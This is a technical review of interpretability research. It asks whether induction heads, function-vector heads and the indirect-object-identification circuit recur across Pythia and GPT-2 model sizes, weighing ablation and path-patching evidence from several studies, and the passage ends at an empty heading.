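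Pythia-160M may really fail on these prompts because it needs a longer match before it copies, while Pythia-1.4B copies after one token. Olsson and colleagues often saw induction heads that match several preceding tokens at once, and a five-token repeat gives such heads much more to match than a single token does. In ordinary text, a single repeated word, such as "the", is weak evidence that the next word will repeat too. The random tokens could also contribute, since they include fragments and rare symbols that a small model may handle badly.

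Even so, failure on these prompts wouldn't show that induction heads are missing. Venkatesh also reports that ablating up to 20 heads did no meaningful damage, but ablation can't reduce performance on a task the model can't do. Venkatesh's attention map shows one dominant head in layer 8 of Pythia-160M, attending where an induction head should. Saldaña Ulloa's strongest head in the same model is 4.6, and ablating it impaired copying.

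The evidence suggests that Pythia-160M has working induction heads and that Venkatesh found at most a kind of prompt on which they fail to give the right answer. Testing the model with both measures on repeats of one to five tokens would show whether the length of the match explains the failure.

Pythia-70M, the smallest of these models, is a better candidate for a lower limit. Its best head has a high induction score, but the copying that this head supports is unreliable. Bayat Makou and colleagues found correct copying in only 30% of prompts made from less common words and 67% of those made from the most common ones.

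### Do induction heads still matter for few-shot learning?

A model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which is called few-shot learning. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", it may continue with "small". Literal copying can't produce "small", which appears nowhere in the prompt, although many researchers had credited few-shot learning to induction heads. Function-vector (FV) heads are another candidate. Their output encodes the task shown in the examples, here giving opposites, and adding that output to the model's computation can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

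To identify FV heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over many correct prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer showed the task, put the head's average output back in, and measured how much the model's score for the right answer rose. The heads that raised this score the most across many tasks counted as FV heads.

Induction heads and function vector (FV) heads are mostly separate. Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads on each score and found no overlap in seven of the 12 models and 5–15% overlap in the other five. But the two scores are related, since in most models a typical FV head had a higher induction score than about 90–95% of all heads. Many FV heads had also behaved as induction heads earlier in training. Ablating the strongest induction heads can therefore also remove heads that function as FV heads.

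Yin and Steinhardt ran their ablations twice to separate the effects. They ablated between 1% and 20% of each model's heads by replacing each head's output with its own average, then tested the model on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. They had not used any of these tasks to identify the FV heads.

The first round removed heads in order of score. Removing induction heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing FV heads hurt it more still. The second round spared the top 2% of FV heads when removing induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when removing FV heads. In models above one billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still hurt it badly, and the gap between the two widened with model size. In Pythia-70M, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

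This seems to contradict Olsson and colleagues because the two groups measured different things. Yin and Steinhardt also tried Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above about 345 million parameters, removing induction heads worsened this score more than removing FV heads did, although the gap between the two effects shrank as the models grew. Induction heads can therefore help a large model predict ordinary text, where names and phrases recur, but contribute little to its few-shot accuracy.

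The trend with size is less clear than the ablations suggest. Pythia-70M had very low FV scores, so its "FV heads" may barely have functioned as FV heads, and their rough equality with induction heads is weak evidence of how the balance changes between larger models. FV scores also didn't rise steadily with size. They were highest in Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B, which Yin and Steinhardt tentatively attribute to those models' wide heads.

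The second round also leaves some induction in place, because the FV heads it spares tend to have fairly high induction scores. Perhaps FV heads combine induction with something else, and few-shot learning needs the combination. Yin and Steinhardt consider this possibility and point out that removing FV heads with low induction scores still hurts accuracy substantially, which is hard to explain if induction is essential to what FV heads do. Their results are good evidence that large models can do without their specialised induction heads on these tasks. An explanation of few-shot learning that relies on induction heads in Pythia-70M therefore can't be assumed to hold in Pythia-6.9B, even though both models have these heads.

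## Does the indirect object circuit of GPT-2 small reappear in larger GPT-2 models?

Most of the circuit reappears in GPT-2 medium, but the last step changes in an important way. In GPT-2 large and XL, the evidence covers only the last step, where name-mover heads again write the answer.

### The circuit in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small seems to perform indirect object identification (IOI) by finding the names in the sentence, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues sorted the 26 attention heads that carry this out into seven classes. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", these heads work at the word after the first "John" (here "and"), the second "John", and the final "to".

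| Class | Heads | Works at | Attends to | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "and" | First "John" | The word before "and" was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Where the first "John" is |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "and" | Where the first "John" is |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Second "John" | Which name to avoid, and where it is |
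| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | A higher score for "Mary" |
| Copy-suppression | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | A lower score for "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Varies | Little, unless the name movers are missing |

The sentence passes through the circuit as follows:

1. At "and", the previous-token heads record that the word before was "John".
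2. At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend straight back to the first one. The induction heads use the record from step 1 to find "and". Here their output serves mainly as a pointer to the first "John", not as a prediction that "and" comes next.
3. At "to", the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and copy the pointer into the final position.
4. The name-mover heads compute their queries from the final position, so the pointer turns their attention away from "John". On average they give 59% of their attention to "Mary", and they copy that name into the output.
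5. The copy-suppression heads also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that they keep the model from being too confident, which limits the loss when it is wrong.

The S-inhibition heads pass on two kinds of information, where the repeated name is and which name it is. To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. In some, the two names had swapped places, and in others, new names stood in the same places. The results roughly fit

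logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name.

The position value is 1 if the heads point to the repeated name's position and −1 if they point to the other name's position. The name value is 1 if the heads carry the repeated name, −1 if they carry the other name, and 0 if they carry an unrelated one. When only the position value was reversed, the model scored the wrong name higher by 0.99. When only the name value was reversed, it still scored the right name higher, by 1.77. Position therefore matters more, and it seems to be relative, since lengthening the sentence's opening made no difference.

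### How good is the evidence for this circuit?

Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by three standards. The first was faithfulness. When they set every head outside the circuit to its average output, the logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. However, a smaller circuit of 13 heads did about as well. It had no backup or copy-suppression heads, only two of the four induction heads, and two of the three duplicate-token heads.

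The second standard was completeness, meaning that removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should leave the two with similar scores. This held when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for sets that would break the match, they found some where the scores differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the full model's normal score. These sets contained heads from several classes, so they don't suggest that the circuit is missing one particular role.

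The third was minimality, which requires every head in the circuit to contribute. Some heads matter only when others are missing, so Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads whose removal would expose each head's contribution. They found such a set for each of the 26 heads, though the two weakest backups contributed only about 1% of the full model's logit difference. Removing a whole class of heads had a much larger effect. The circuit's logit difference was 0.24 without its four S-inhibition heads and 0.60 without its three duplicate-token heads. Removing the two copy-suppression heads raised it to 4.07.

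Backup heads complicate any comparison based on ablation. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name-mover heads in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They classified eight of these as backups, using a cut-off they call arbitrary. They suspect the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. If ablating a larger model's name movers barely changes the logit difference, those heads could still produce most of it in normal use.

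The MLPs, which stayed intact in these tests, also matter. Ablating any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but ablating all of them made the model prefer the wrong name by 1.1.

The proposed procedure predicts one of the model's weaknesses. If the model discards repeated names, then repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the share of prompts on which the model wrongly preferred "John" rose from 0.7% to 23%. When they added another mention of "John" instead, the share fell to 0.4%. The model still got most of the prompts that repeated "Mary" right, so the procedure must involve more than discarding every repeated name.

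Based on these tests, the circuit is a good guide to which roles to look for in a larger model, but it is less reliable for predicting the number of heads, since 13 heads can do about as well as 26 in normal use.

### Can GPT-2 small do the task at all?

Two papers report much lower IOI accuracy for GPT-2 small than Wang and colleagues did. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) concludes that the model does not solve IOI. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) reports 79.7% accuracy. The three studies use different prompts and, more importantly, different definitions of a correct answer.

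| | Wang and colleagues | Moghadasi and Ghaderi | Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100,000 | 300 | 500 |
| Templates | 15, each with the names in either order | 4 | 1, with the names in either order |
| Right name scores above the wrong one | 99.3% | Not reported | 57% |
| Right name comes first | Not reported | 79.7% (first word generated) | 13% (top-ranked token) |

The figure from Moghadasi and Ghaderi is compatible with the original one because they counted an answer as correct only if the model's continuation began with the right name. A model can score "Mary" above "John" and still continue with "the" or "his". In Wang and colleagues' test, GPT-2 small gave the right name an average probability of only 49%.

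Most of the failures that Moghadasi and Ghaderi found also came from a single phrase, "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that object, but on only 19 of the 255 prompts (7.5%) with the other seven objects. They first suspected that "keys" activated a representation of cryptographic keys that disrupted the task, but removing that representation didn't help. A simpler explanation may be that "the keys to" often continues with "the", as in "the keys to the car". Their scoring would count "the" as a failure even if "Mary" scored well above "John". In five random draws of 300 prompts, overall accuracy ranged from 79.7% to 85.7%.

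Scoring can't explain Xu's 57%, because Wang and colleagues compared the two names in the same way and found 99.3%. The template is also an unlikely cause. Xu used "When [name] and [name] went to the [place], [name] gave a [object] to", which differs from one of Wang and colleagues' templates only in starting with "When" instead of "After". Accuracy also varied little between the four templates Moghadasi and Ghaderi used.

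The most likely explanation is that Xu tested a different model. *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu's earlier paper in the same series, lists its "GPT-2 124M" as a model trained with nanoGPT, an open-source program for training GPT-2-style models. That model was trained on FineWeb-10B, a collection of web text, and has the same layout as GPT-2 small but not OpenAI's weights. Xu's IOI paper uses the same label without specifying the weights, so the explanation is an inference, but it would account for the whole gap.

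OpenAI's GPT-2 small reliably prefers the right name, whatever model Xu used. He et al. also found this, for GPT-2 small and for five models of the same design trained from different seeds. Xu's low score is therefore no reason to doubt the original circuit or to think that a model of this size is too small for the task.

### GPT-2 medium has the main roles and connections

Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium. As in GPT-2 small, a few heads had most of the direct effect on the logits, but not all of them attended to the two names. They took this as a sign that the behaviour was more complex than in GPT-2 small and left it for later work.

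Merullo and colleagues then used path patching on 1,000 sentences, for all of which GPT-2 medium gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. In three rounds, they traced the heads that act directly on the logits, those that influence the name movers' queries, and those that supply the information the S-inhibition heads copy.

| Role | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Not traced |
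| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Present, probably including 6.4 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 6.15, 7.2, 9.9 and others |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 14.14, 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5, 19.15 and others |
| Copy-suppression | 10.7, 11.10 | 19.1 |
| Backup name-mover | Eight heads | Not traced |

(Merullo and colleagues print the third S-inhibition head as 13.13 in some places and 13.14 in others. They name head 6.4 in a related task that uses mostly the same heads.)

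In both GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, heads that detect the repeated name feed the S-inhibition heads, which act on the name movers. GPT-2 medium therefore shares the main connections of GPT-2 small's circuit as well as its main roles.

The Colored Objects task provides further evidence for the link between S-inhibition and name-mover heads. The prompt lists three objects of different colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The name-mover heads from IOI were active, but the S-inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours, so they did little to rule out the wrong ones.

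Merullo and colleagues forced the three S-inhibition heads to attend to the two wrong colours. If these heads have the same function as in IOI, the name movers should attend less to those colours. They did, and accuracy rose to 81.5%. Forcing head 19.1 to attend to the wrong colours as well raised accuracy to 93.7% and caused no new mistakes. The link between S-inhibition heads and name movers is therefore not specific to sentences about people. The heads' attention was set by hand in this experiment, whereas path patching on IOI shows that the model uses the link on its own.

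### Head 19.1 rejects the repeated name directly

The main change in GPT-2 medium is in copy suppression. In GPT-2 small, the two copy-suppression heads attend to "Mary", the correct answer, and lower its logit. Head 19.1 of GPT-2 medium attends only to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit, which helps the model choose "Mary". Using path patching, Merullo and colleagues found that this head was the most important of the heads that act on the logits.

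GPT-2 medium therefore has two mechanisms that keep it from predicting "John". The S-inhibition heads keep the name movers from copying "John", as in GPT-2 small, and head 19.1 directly lowers the score of "John". S-inhibition head 12.3 also writes against the name it attends to, but its direct effect on the logits is small.

Head 19.1 attends to only one of the two names, which may explain part of what Wang and colleagues noticed in their first look. They did not name the heads they saw, so it isn't clear whether head 19.1 accounts for everything they noticed.

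The two ways of rejecting "John" also seem to depend on different heads. Merullo and colleagues found that the attention of head 19.1 depends mainly on heads 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9, not on the S-inhibition heads that direct the name movers. Heads 16.0 and 18.2 showed no obvious attention pattern, so it is still unclear how head 19.1 finds the repeated name.

GPT-2 small may contain a weak version of the same mechanism. An appendix to Wang and colleagues' paper describes one backup head, 9.7, as attending to the second "John" and writing negatively, although the main text describes one backup head as copying that name. If the appendix is right, a function that is minor in GPT-2 small may have become major in the larger model.

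Merullo and colleagues suggest that a larger model may be better at separating what its name movers and copy-suppression heads attend to. That is plausible, but with only one training run of each size, the difference could also be due to chance. Another GPT-2 medium trained from a different seed might have no head like 19.1.

GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium both have copy-suppression heads, but these heads make the right answer less likely in GPT-2 small and more likely in GPT-2 medium. A comparison that recorded only which head roles are present in each model would miss this difference.

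Several parts of the original circuit are still untested in GPT-2 medium. Merullo and colleagues say that all the components are active there, but their path patching stopped at the induction and duplicate-token heads, so it didn't test whether previous-token heads provide input to the induction heads. They also don't report a faithfulness score to compare with the 87% for GPT-2 small, and they didn't repeat the experiment that distinguished position information from name information. The S-inhibition heads affect the name movers in the same way in both models, but those in GPT-2 medium might rely more on which name is repeated than on where it is.

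### In GPT-2 large and XL, only the last step has been tested

In an appendix, Merullo and colleagues describe a preliminary analysis of the two largest models. They path patched from each attention head to the logits, listed the ten most important heads for IOI, and checked whether those heads had similar functions in the Colored Objects task.

| | GPT-2 large | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Name-mover heads | 21.8, 22.0, 23.13, 26.14, 27.17 | 35.17, 36.17, 38.12, 39.4 |
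| Copy-suppression heads | None named | 39.9 |
| Other heads in the top ten | 20.14, 29.0, 30.10, 30.13, 32.18 | 28.22, 37.15, 40.4, 41.9, 42.7 |

Name-mover heads recur in all four sizes of GPT-2. In each model, they are in the second half of the layers, from about 58% of the way up in GPT-2 large to about 81% in GPT-2 XL.

Merullo and colleagues say that most of the important heads in both models are name movers, but they specify a role for only five of the ten in each model. Some of the other heads might move names in IOI without moving colours in the second task. Others might lower the score of the repeated name, as head 19.1 does in GPT-2 medium. Copy-suppression head 39.9 in GPT-2 XL is an obvious candidate for this, but the appendix doesn't show which name it attends to, so we can't tell whether it helps or harms the answer.

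The larger gap in the evidence concerns the circuit's earlier steps. Because Merullo and colleagues patched only from heads to logits, they did not test what makes the name movers copy "Mary" rather than "John" in these two models. S-inhibition heads may control this, as in the smaller models, but the presence of name movers does not establish it. A head that copies names is useful in many tasks and could be controlled by a different mechanism. Even in GPT-2 medium, different heads control the name movers in the Colored Objects task, and they indicate which object the question is about rather than which name to avoid.

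*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) provides a different kind of evidence, which extends to GPT-2 large. The study looked for a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that controls the answer, without identifying which heads produce it. It did this at the second mention of the subject ("John") and at the end of the prompt. Intervening on these directions reversed the model's preference between the names in GPT-2 small, medium and large, and in three models from other developers.

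These are two of the positions where the circuit in GPT-2 small operates, so the result is consistent with all three models using a similar route. The directions are also partly similar across models. The study compared every pair of the six models after removing the similarity that the task itself would produce. The best-matching directions had an average correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.29 when the prompts were shuffled. That average includes the models from other developers, so it doesn't measure how similar the GPT-2 models are to one another.

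The information may also be arranged differently in the larger models. In GPT-2 small, 13 directions at the second "John" were enough to control the answer without any at the end of the prompt. GPT-2 medium needed 64, and in GPT-2 large neither position was enough by itself. This could mean that less of the information passes through the second "John" alone, though it doesn't show which heads carry the rest.

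Two more rounds of path patching in GPT-2 XL would answer much of this question. The first could test which earlier heads change the queries of heads 35.17, 36.17, 38.12 and 39.4. The second could test whether those earlier heads take their information from duplicate-token or induction heads. If they do, and if they attend from "to" to the second "John", this would show that the main connections of the original circuit also exist in a model with twelve times as many parameters.

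## Does the indirect object circuit reappear across Pythia sizes?

Tigges and colleagues found the main head roles and connections of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in five Pythia models, from 160M to 2.8B parameters. Xu removed groups of heads from one of these models, Pythia-1B, and concluded that it relies on different heads than GPT-2 small does. The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they chose heads differently and measured different effects. Neither explains why Pythia-1B depends so heavily on its previous-token heads.

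### The circuit in Pythia-160M

Tigges and colleagues used 70 IOI sentences made with Wang and colleagues' generator. Larger sets did not give significantly better results. Every Pythia model except the smallest ended training with about the same score on the task. The circuit analysis leaves out Pythia-70M, which doesn't learn the task, and Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B, which would have taken too much compute.

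They first worked out the circuit of the fully trained Pythia-160M by path patching, following the original analysis of GPT-2 small. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", it works as follows:

1. Induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads take this information and pass on which name occurred twice and where it stands.
3. Name-mover heads use both kinds of information to attend to "Mary", and copy that name to the end of the sentence.
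4. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

The S-inhibition heads direct the name movers but not the copy-suppression heads, which may not need direction. Tigges and colleagues explain that both names already have high scores by the time the copy-suppression heads act, and that these heads lower the score of whichever name has appeared more often.

A separate analysis of Pythia-160M supports part of this picture. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) split the weights of attention heads into components that each write along a single direction in the residual stream. Using path patching, they found an S-inhibition head, 6.6, that acts on a name-mover head, 9.5, almost entirely through one component. The sign of that component's output depends on whether the model should avoid the first or second name in the sentence. Subtracting the component from head 6.6 weakened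 the name mover's preference for the correct name.

In GPT-2 small, Merullo and colleagues found that S-inhibition head 8.10 has a component of the same kind. Turning it up or down switched the name mover's attention between the first and second names, whichever was correct. This is some of the best evidence that a head role involves the same computation in both families, since both heads signal the position of the name to avoid. But the two models are about the same size, so this doesn't show that the computation stays the same as Pythia grows.

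The weights of induction head 4.11 in Pythia-160M also closely match what this component reads. This match is consistent with the first two steps above, but Merullo and colleagues inferred the link from the weights and left a full analysis for later work.

### The same steps in larger Pythia models

Tigges and colleagues then used the three ratios described earlier to test whether heads with these roles also account for most of the effect at each step in the larger models. Name-mover and copy-suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the attention heads' direct effect on the answer. The ratios for the two earlier steps, from S-inhibition heads to name movers and from induction or duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads, were generally above 50%.

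The figure for the final step is the most convincing. Heads without a known role account for less than 30% of the direct effect there, and the tests for known roles cover both what a head writes and where it attends. At the earlier steps, unclassified heads could account for almost half of the effect, and the lenient test for induction heads may have inflated the last ratio.

In all five Pythia models, heads that signal the position of the repeated name have a large share of the influence on the name movers. The ratio for S-inhibition heads establishes this because a head counted as one only if it passed on that position in a way that changed the name movers' attention. It is still unknown whether the same is true of GPT-2 medium.

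| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M | Larger Pythia models, up to 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that detect the repeated name | Induction and duplicate-token | Induction only | Induction and duplicate-token |
| Heads that direct the name movers | S-inhibition | S-inhibition | S-inhibition |
| Heads that copy "Mary" | Name-mover | Name-mover | Name-mover |
| Effect of copy-suppression heads | Lower "Mary" | Lower "John" | Lower "John" |
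| Role of previous-token heads | Feed the induction heads | Not measured | Not measured |

Unlike the larger Pythia models, Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit. The test for these heads is easy to pass, so it probably didn't miss an important one. In GPT-2 small, induction and duplicate-token heads both point to the first "John", and a model could manage with either kind. Pythia-160M therefore seems to get this information from induction heads alone, while the larger models have both kinds. Size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because GPT-2 small has the same number of layers and heads as Pythia-160M and uses duplicate-token heads.

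The copy-suppression heads differ more sharply between Pythia and GPT-2 small. In Pythia they make the right answer more likely, as head 19.1 does in GPT-2 medium, whereas in GPT-2 small they make it less likely. Tigges and colleagues report this for Pythia as a whole, not for each size. If it holds in Pythia-160M, a model doesn't have to be larger than GPT-2 small to use copy suppression against the wrong name. The change between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium would then need an explanation other than size, such as chance differences between training runs.

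Tigges and colleagues give two rules for including heads, and the stricter one would exclude any copy-suppression head that works against the right answer. Their result shows that Pythia has helpful copy-suppression heads, but it may not rule out harmful ones.

There is much less evidence above 2.8B parameters. Venkatesh ablated heads one at a time on 20 IOI sentences in Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B. Ablating single heads measures how much each one matters but can't show which heads feed into which, so it doesn't extend the comparison of connections to Pythia-6.9B.

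### Removing groups of heads from Pythia-1B

Xu provides the strongest evidence against a shared circuit. The study measured the attention patterns of every head in Pythia-1B. It used these patterns, rather than the heads' effect on the answer, to select four groups of candidates, named after roles in the GPT-2 small circuit.

| Candidates | How Xu selected them | Number in Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
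| Previous-token | Attend to the preceding token at least 100 times as much as the baseline for other tokens | 8 |
| Induction | Attend to the token after an earlier match at least 50 times as much as the baseline | 3 |
| Name-mover | At "to", have the highest ratio of attention on "Mary" to attention on "John" | 5 |
| S-inhibition | At "to", give at least 10% of their attention to one mention of "John", and at least twice as much as to "Mary" | 5 |

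Xu then ablated each group by replacing its heads' outputs with their averages over the test prompts. The main measure was accuracy, the share of the 500 prompts on which the model ranked the right name first as the next word. For the name-mover and S-inhibition candidates, Xu repeated the ablation with ten random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads from the same layers.

The same tests covered two models from outside the Pythia family, OLMo-1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of its MLP units and uses about 1 billion of the model's roughly 7 billion parameters. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points, with the average change and standard deviation for the random sets in brackets.

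| Heads removed | Pythia-1B | OLMo-1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| S-inhibition | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |

In Pythia-1B, removing the eight previous-token heads reduced accuracy to about 8%. Removing the name-mover candidates slightly increased accuracy, as did removing what Xu calls the entire late-layer set. Xu concludes that the earlier layers have already computed the answer, and that the heads attending to "Mary" merely reflect it.

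Another result complicates that conclusion. When Xu removed the name-mover and S-inhibition candidates together, accuracy fell by 53 points to 37.6%. The average logit difference fell from 4.00 to −0.47, so the model now slightly favoured "John" on average. Xu takes this as evidence of a second, partly redundant route through the later layers.

Different groups of heads mattered most in the other two models. OLMo-1B depended mainly on its S-inhibition candidates. Removing its name-mover candidates did only slightly more damage than removing random heads, a difference of less than one standard deviation. In OLMoE, removing the name-mover candidates lowered accuracy by 18 points, while removing random heads had almost no effect. Removing OLMoE's S-inhibition candidates hardly changed its accuracy but cut the logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95.

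These differences give reason not to assume that a circuit carries over to another model family. They are weak evidence about the effect of size, since all three models use about a billion parameters per token and only one is a Pythia model. OLMo-1B and OLMoE also differ from Pythia-1B in design and training text.

### Higher accuracy didn't mean a better choice between the names

Removing the name-mover candidates from Pythia-1B raises accuracy, but this isn't clear evidence that the model doesn't need them. Xu's accuracy measure combines whether the model ranks "Mary" above "John" with whether its top prediction is a name at all.

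Before any ablation, Pythia-1B scored the right name above the wrong one on 99.8% of prompts but ranked it first on only 90.4%. In nearly all of its errors, therefore, some other word outranked both names. Better discrimination between the names could add at most 0.2 points to its accuracy, so almost all of the 7-point gain must have come from the right name overtaking words such as "the". The gain is also only about one standard deviation above the average for random heads, so it may not be specific to these five heads.

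The same effect is larger in OLMoE. With its previous-token heads in place, the model already ranked the right name above the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, so the 26 points it gained without them can't come from choosing better between "Mary" and "John" either.

Removing Pythia-1B's name-mover candidates could have reduced the preference for "Mary" without reducing accuracy. If the logit difference fell from 4 to 2, for example, the model would still prefer "Mary" to "John" on most prompts. Xu recommends reporting both logit difference and accuracy, but gives only accuracy for this ablation.

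Removing the name-mover and S-inhibition candidates together is more informative, because the logit difference did change sign. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that earlier layers have already determined the answer. If they had, the model should still have preferred "Mary" without these ten heads, which are all in layers 8 to 13. The previous-token heads were intact, but they weren't enough to maintain that preference. Xu reports no comparison with removing ten random heads, so general damage could explain part of the drop, though it seems unlikely to fully explain the reversal of a preference that held on 99.8% of prompts.

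### GPT-2 small would also look unusual by this test

Tigges and colleagues used path patching to measure what each head itself contributed to the answer. Xu used group ablation, so the outputs of all later components could change when a head was removed. Removing a head that contributes a great deal can therefore do little harm if other heads compensate.

In GPT-2 small, ablating all three name movers does little harm because later heads compensate. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced this recovery to two kinds of head. Backup heads raise the score of the correct name, "Mary". Copy-suppression heads, which lower the scores of words the model already predicts, lower "Mary" less because the model now predicts it less strongly.

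Compensation occurs in Pythia-1B too. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) replaced the output of one head at a time on a million tokens of the model's training text, and compared the loss of that head's direct contribution with the change in the final logits. Many heads in the later layers affected the logits less than their direct contributions implied. The repair was incomplete and usually left a small but noticeable loss. The study didn't test IOI or groups of five heads, so it doesn't show whether Pythia-1B compensated in Xu's experiment.

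By Xu's standard, the name movers of GPT-2 small might also count as heads that attend to the right name without causing the answer. The near absence of harm in Pythia-1B is therefore not good evidence of a different mechanism. A direct comparison would have helped, but the small GPT-2-style model that Xu tested failed the task, so it couldn't serve as a check on the method.

### The candidates may not be the heads that matter

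The two studies may also have examined different heads. Tigges and colleagues chose heads by their effect on the logits and then tested whether they copy names. Xu selected name-mover candidates by a ratio of two attention weights, with no minimum for either. A head that gives 1% of its attention to "Mary" and 0.1% to "John" would get a ratio of 10 and outrank a head that gives them 60% and 10%. Xu's test also does not establish that a head copies the name it attends to.

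Xu's rule for selecting S-inhibition heads can't distinguish them from helpful copy-suppression heads, because both attend to "John". Xu describes the S-inhibition heads of OLMo-1B as reducing the score of the repeated name, which is what copy-suppression heads do.

The order of the layers suggests that the same mixture may exist in Pythia-1B. The S-inhibition candidates are heads 8.7, 9.1, 9.6, 12.1 and 12.4, and the name-mover candidates are 10.4, 10.5, 10.6, 11.7 and 13.1. Head 12.1 is the strongest S-inhibition candidate, with half of its attention on one mention of "John". But 12.1 and 12.4 come after four of the five name-mover candidates, so they can't influence those four. They could still direct 13.1, or they could be lowering the score of "John" themselves.

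If some of the ten heads are copy-suppression heads, Xu's results fit quite well with the circuit that Tigges and colleagues describe. Name movers raise "Mary" and copy-suppression heads lower "John", so either group might keep "Mary" ahead when the other is missing. Removing both would then do far more harm than removing one. Removing the name-mover candidates alone caused no drop, but removing them after the S-inhibition candidates caused a further drop of about 20 points. This account is speculative until someone measures what the ten heads write.

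### The previous-token result lacks an adequate control

The 82-point loss is the largest effect in Xu's IOI experiments. It doesn't directly contradict Tigges and colleagues, whose ratios cover the circuit only as far back as the heads that feed the S-inhibition heads, which leaves out the previous-token heads. The original GPT-2 small circuit includes previous-token heads, so Pythia-1B could be expected to need them, but the effect is surprisingly large.

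The known route through the induction heads doesn't easily explain why IOI depends on the previous-token heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* found that removing the same eight previous-token heads eliminated Pythia-1B's ability to continue repeated random tokens. Removing its three strongest induction heads had almost the same effect, cutting accuracy on that test from 4.05% to 0.25%. If the previous-token heads served IOI mainly by feeding these three heads, removing the three should have damaged IOI badly as well, but IOI performance fell by only one point.

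Duplicate-token heads could explain why the induction heads were dispensable, since they supply the same information and Xu didn't remove them. But they don't depend on previous-token heads, so they should also have reduced the loss from removing those. Xu may also have left weaker induction heads in place, since *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) found that selecting heads by attention pattern misses some that matter for induction. Even so, much of the 82-point loss probably reflects some other use of the previous-token heads.

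One such use could be recognising phrases. Without information about neighbouring words, the model might not identify "gave a drink to" as a phrase that should be followed by a person. It might then rank "the" first while still scoring "Mary" above "John". The logit difference would show whether this happened, but Xu doesn't report it for this ablation.

It also matters whether eight other heads from the same layers would have done similar damage. Xu describes the effect as infinitely larger than that of random heads, but the published comparison with ten random sets covers only the name-mover and S-inhibition candidates on this task, not the previous-token heads.

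The earlier paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, doesn't fill the gap. Its random-head results are identical for the previous-token and induction ablations, at 4.40% for Pythia-1B, 2.20% for OLMo-1B and 1.30% for OLMoE. The two sets of ablations removed different numbers of heads from different layers, so matched controls would be unlikely to agree in all three models. The paper seems to have reused the controls for the smaller induction groups in the previous-token comparison. It also measured continuation of random tokens rather than IOI, and replaced the heads' outputs with zero rather than an average.

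Random ablations in Pythia-1B can also have large and erratic effects. When *Spectral Probe-Circuits* used eight new random sets of heads to repeat a control for a larger group of induction heads, accuracy on repeated tokens ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%, against 4.05% for the intact model. On another of Xu's tasks, continuing a series such as days or numbers, removing five random heads from layers 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8 lowered accuracy by 21 points on average and by 73 in the worst case. Some of those random sets may have included previous-token heads, in which case they don't reliably show the effect of removing ordinary heads. But the previous-token heads lie in layers 1 to 7, so a matched control is needed in this part of the model.

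The damage doesn't seem to be simply general, since removing the same eight heads left Pythia-1B's accuracy on greater-than comparison unchanged and lowered it by only about 6 points on a task that asks which city a named person lives in. Accuracy on continuing a series fell by 28 points, however, so these heads serve several tasks, though the model can still do others without them. Pythia-1B probably needs its previous-token heads to put the right name first, but it isn't clear how much of that need has to do with choosing between the names.

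### An experiment that would decide

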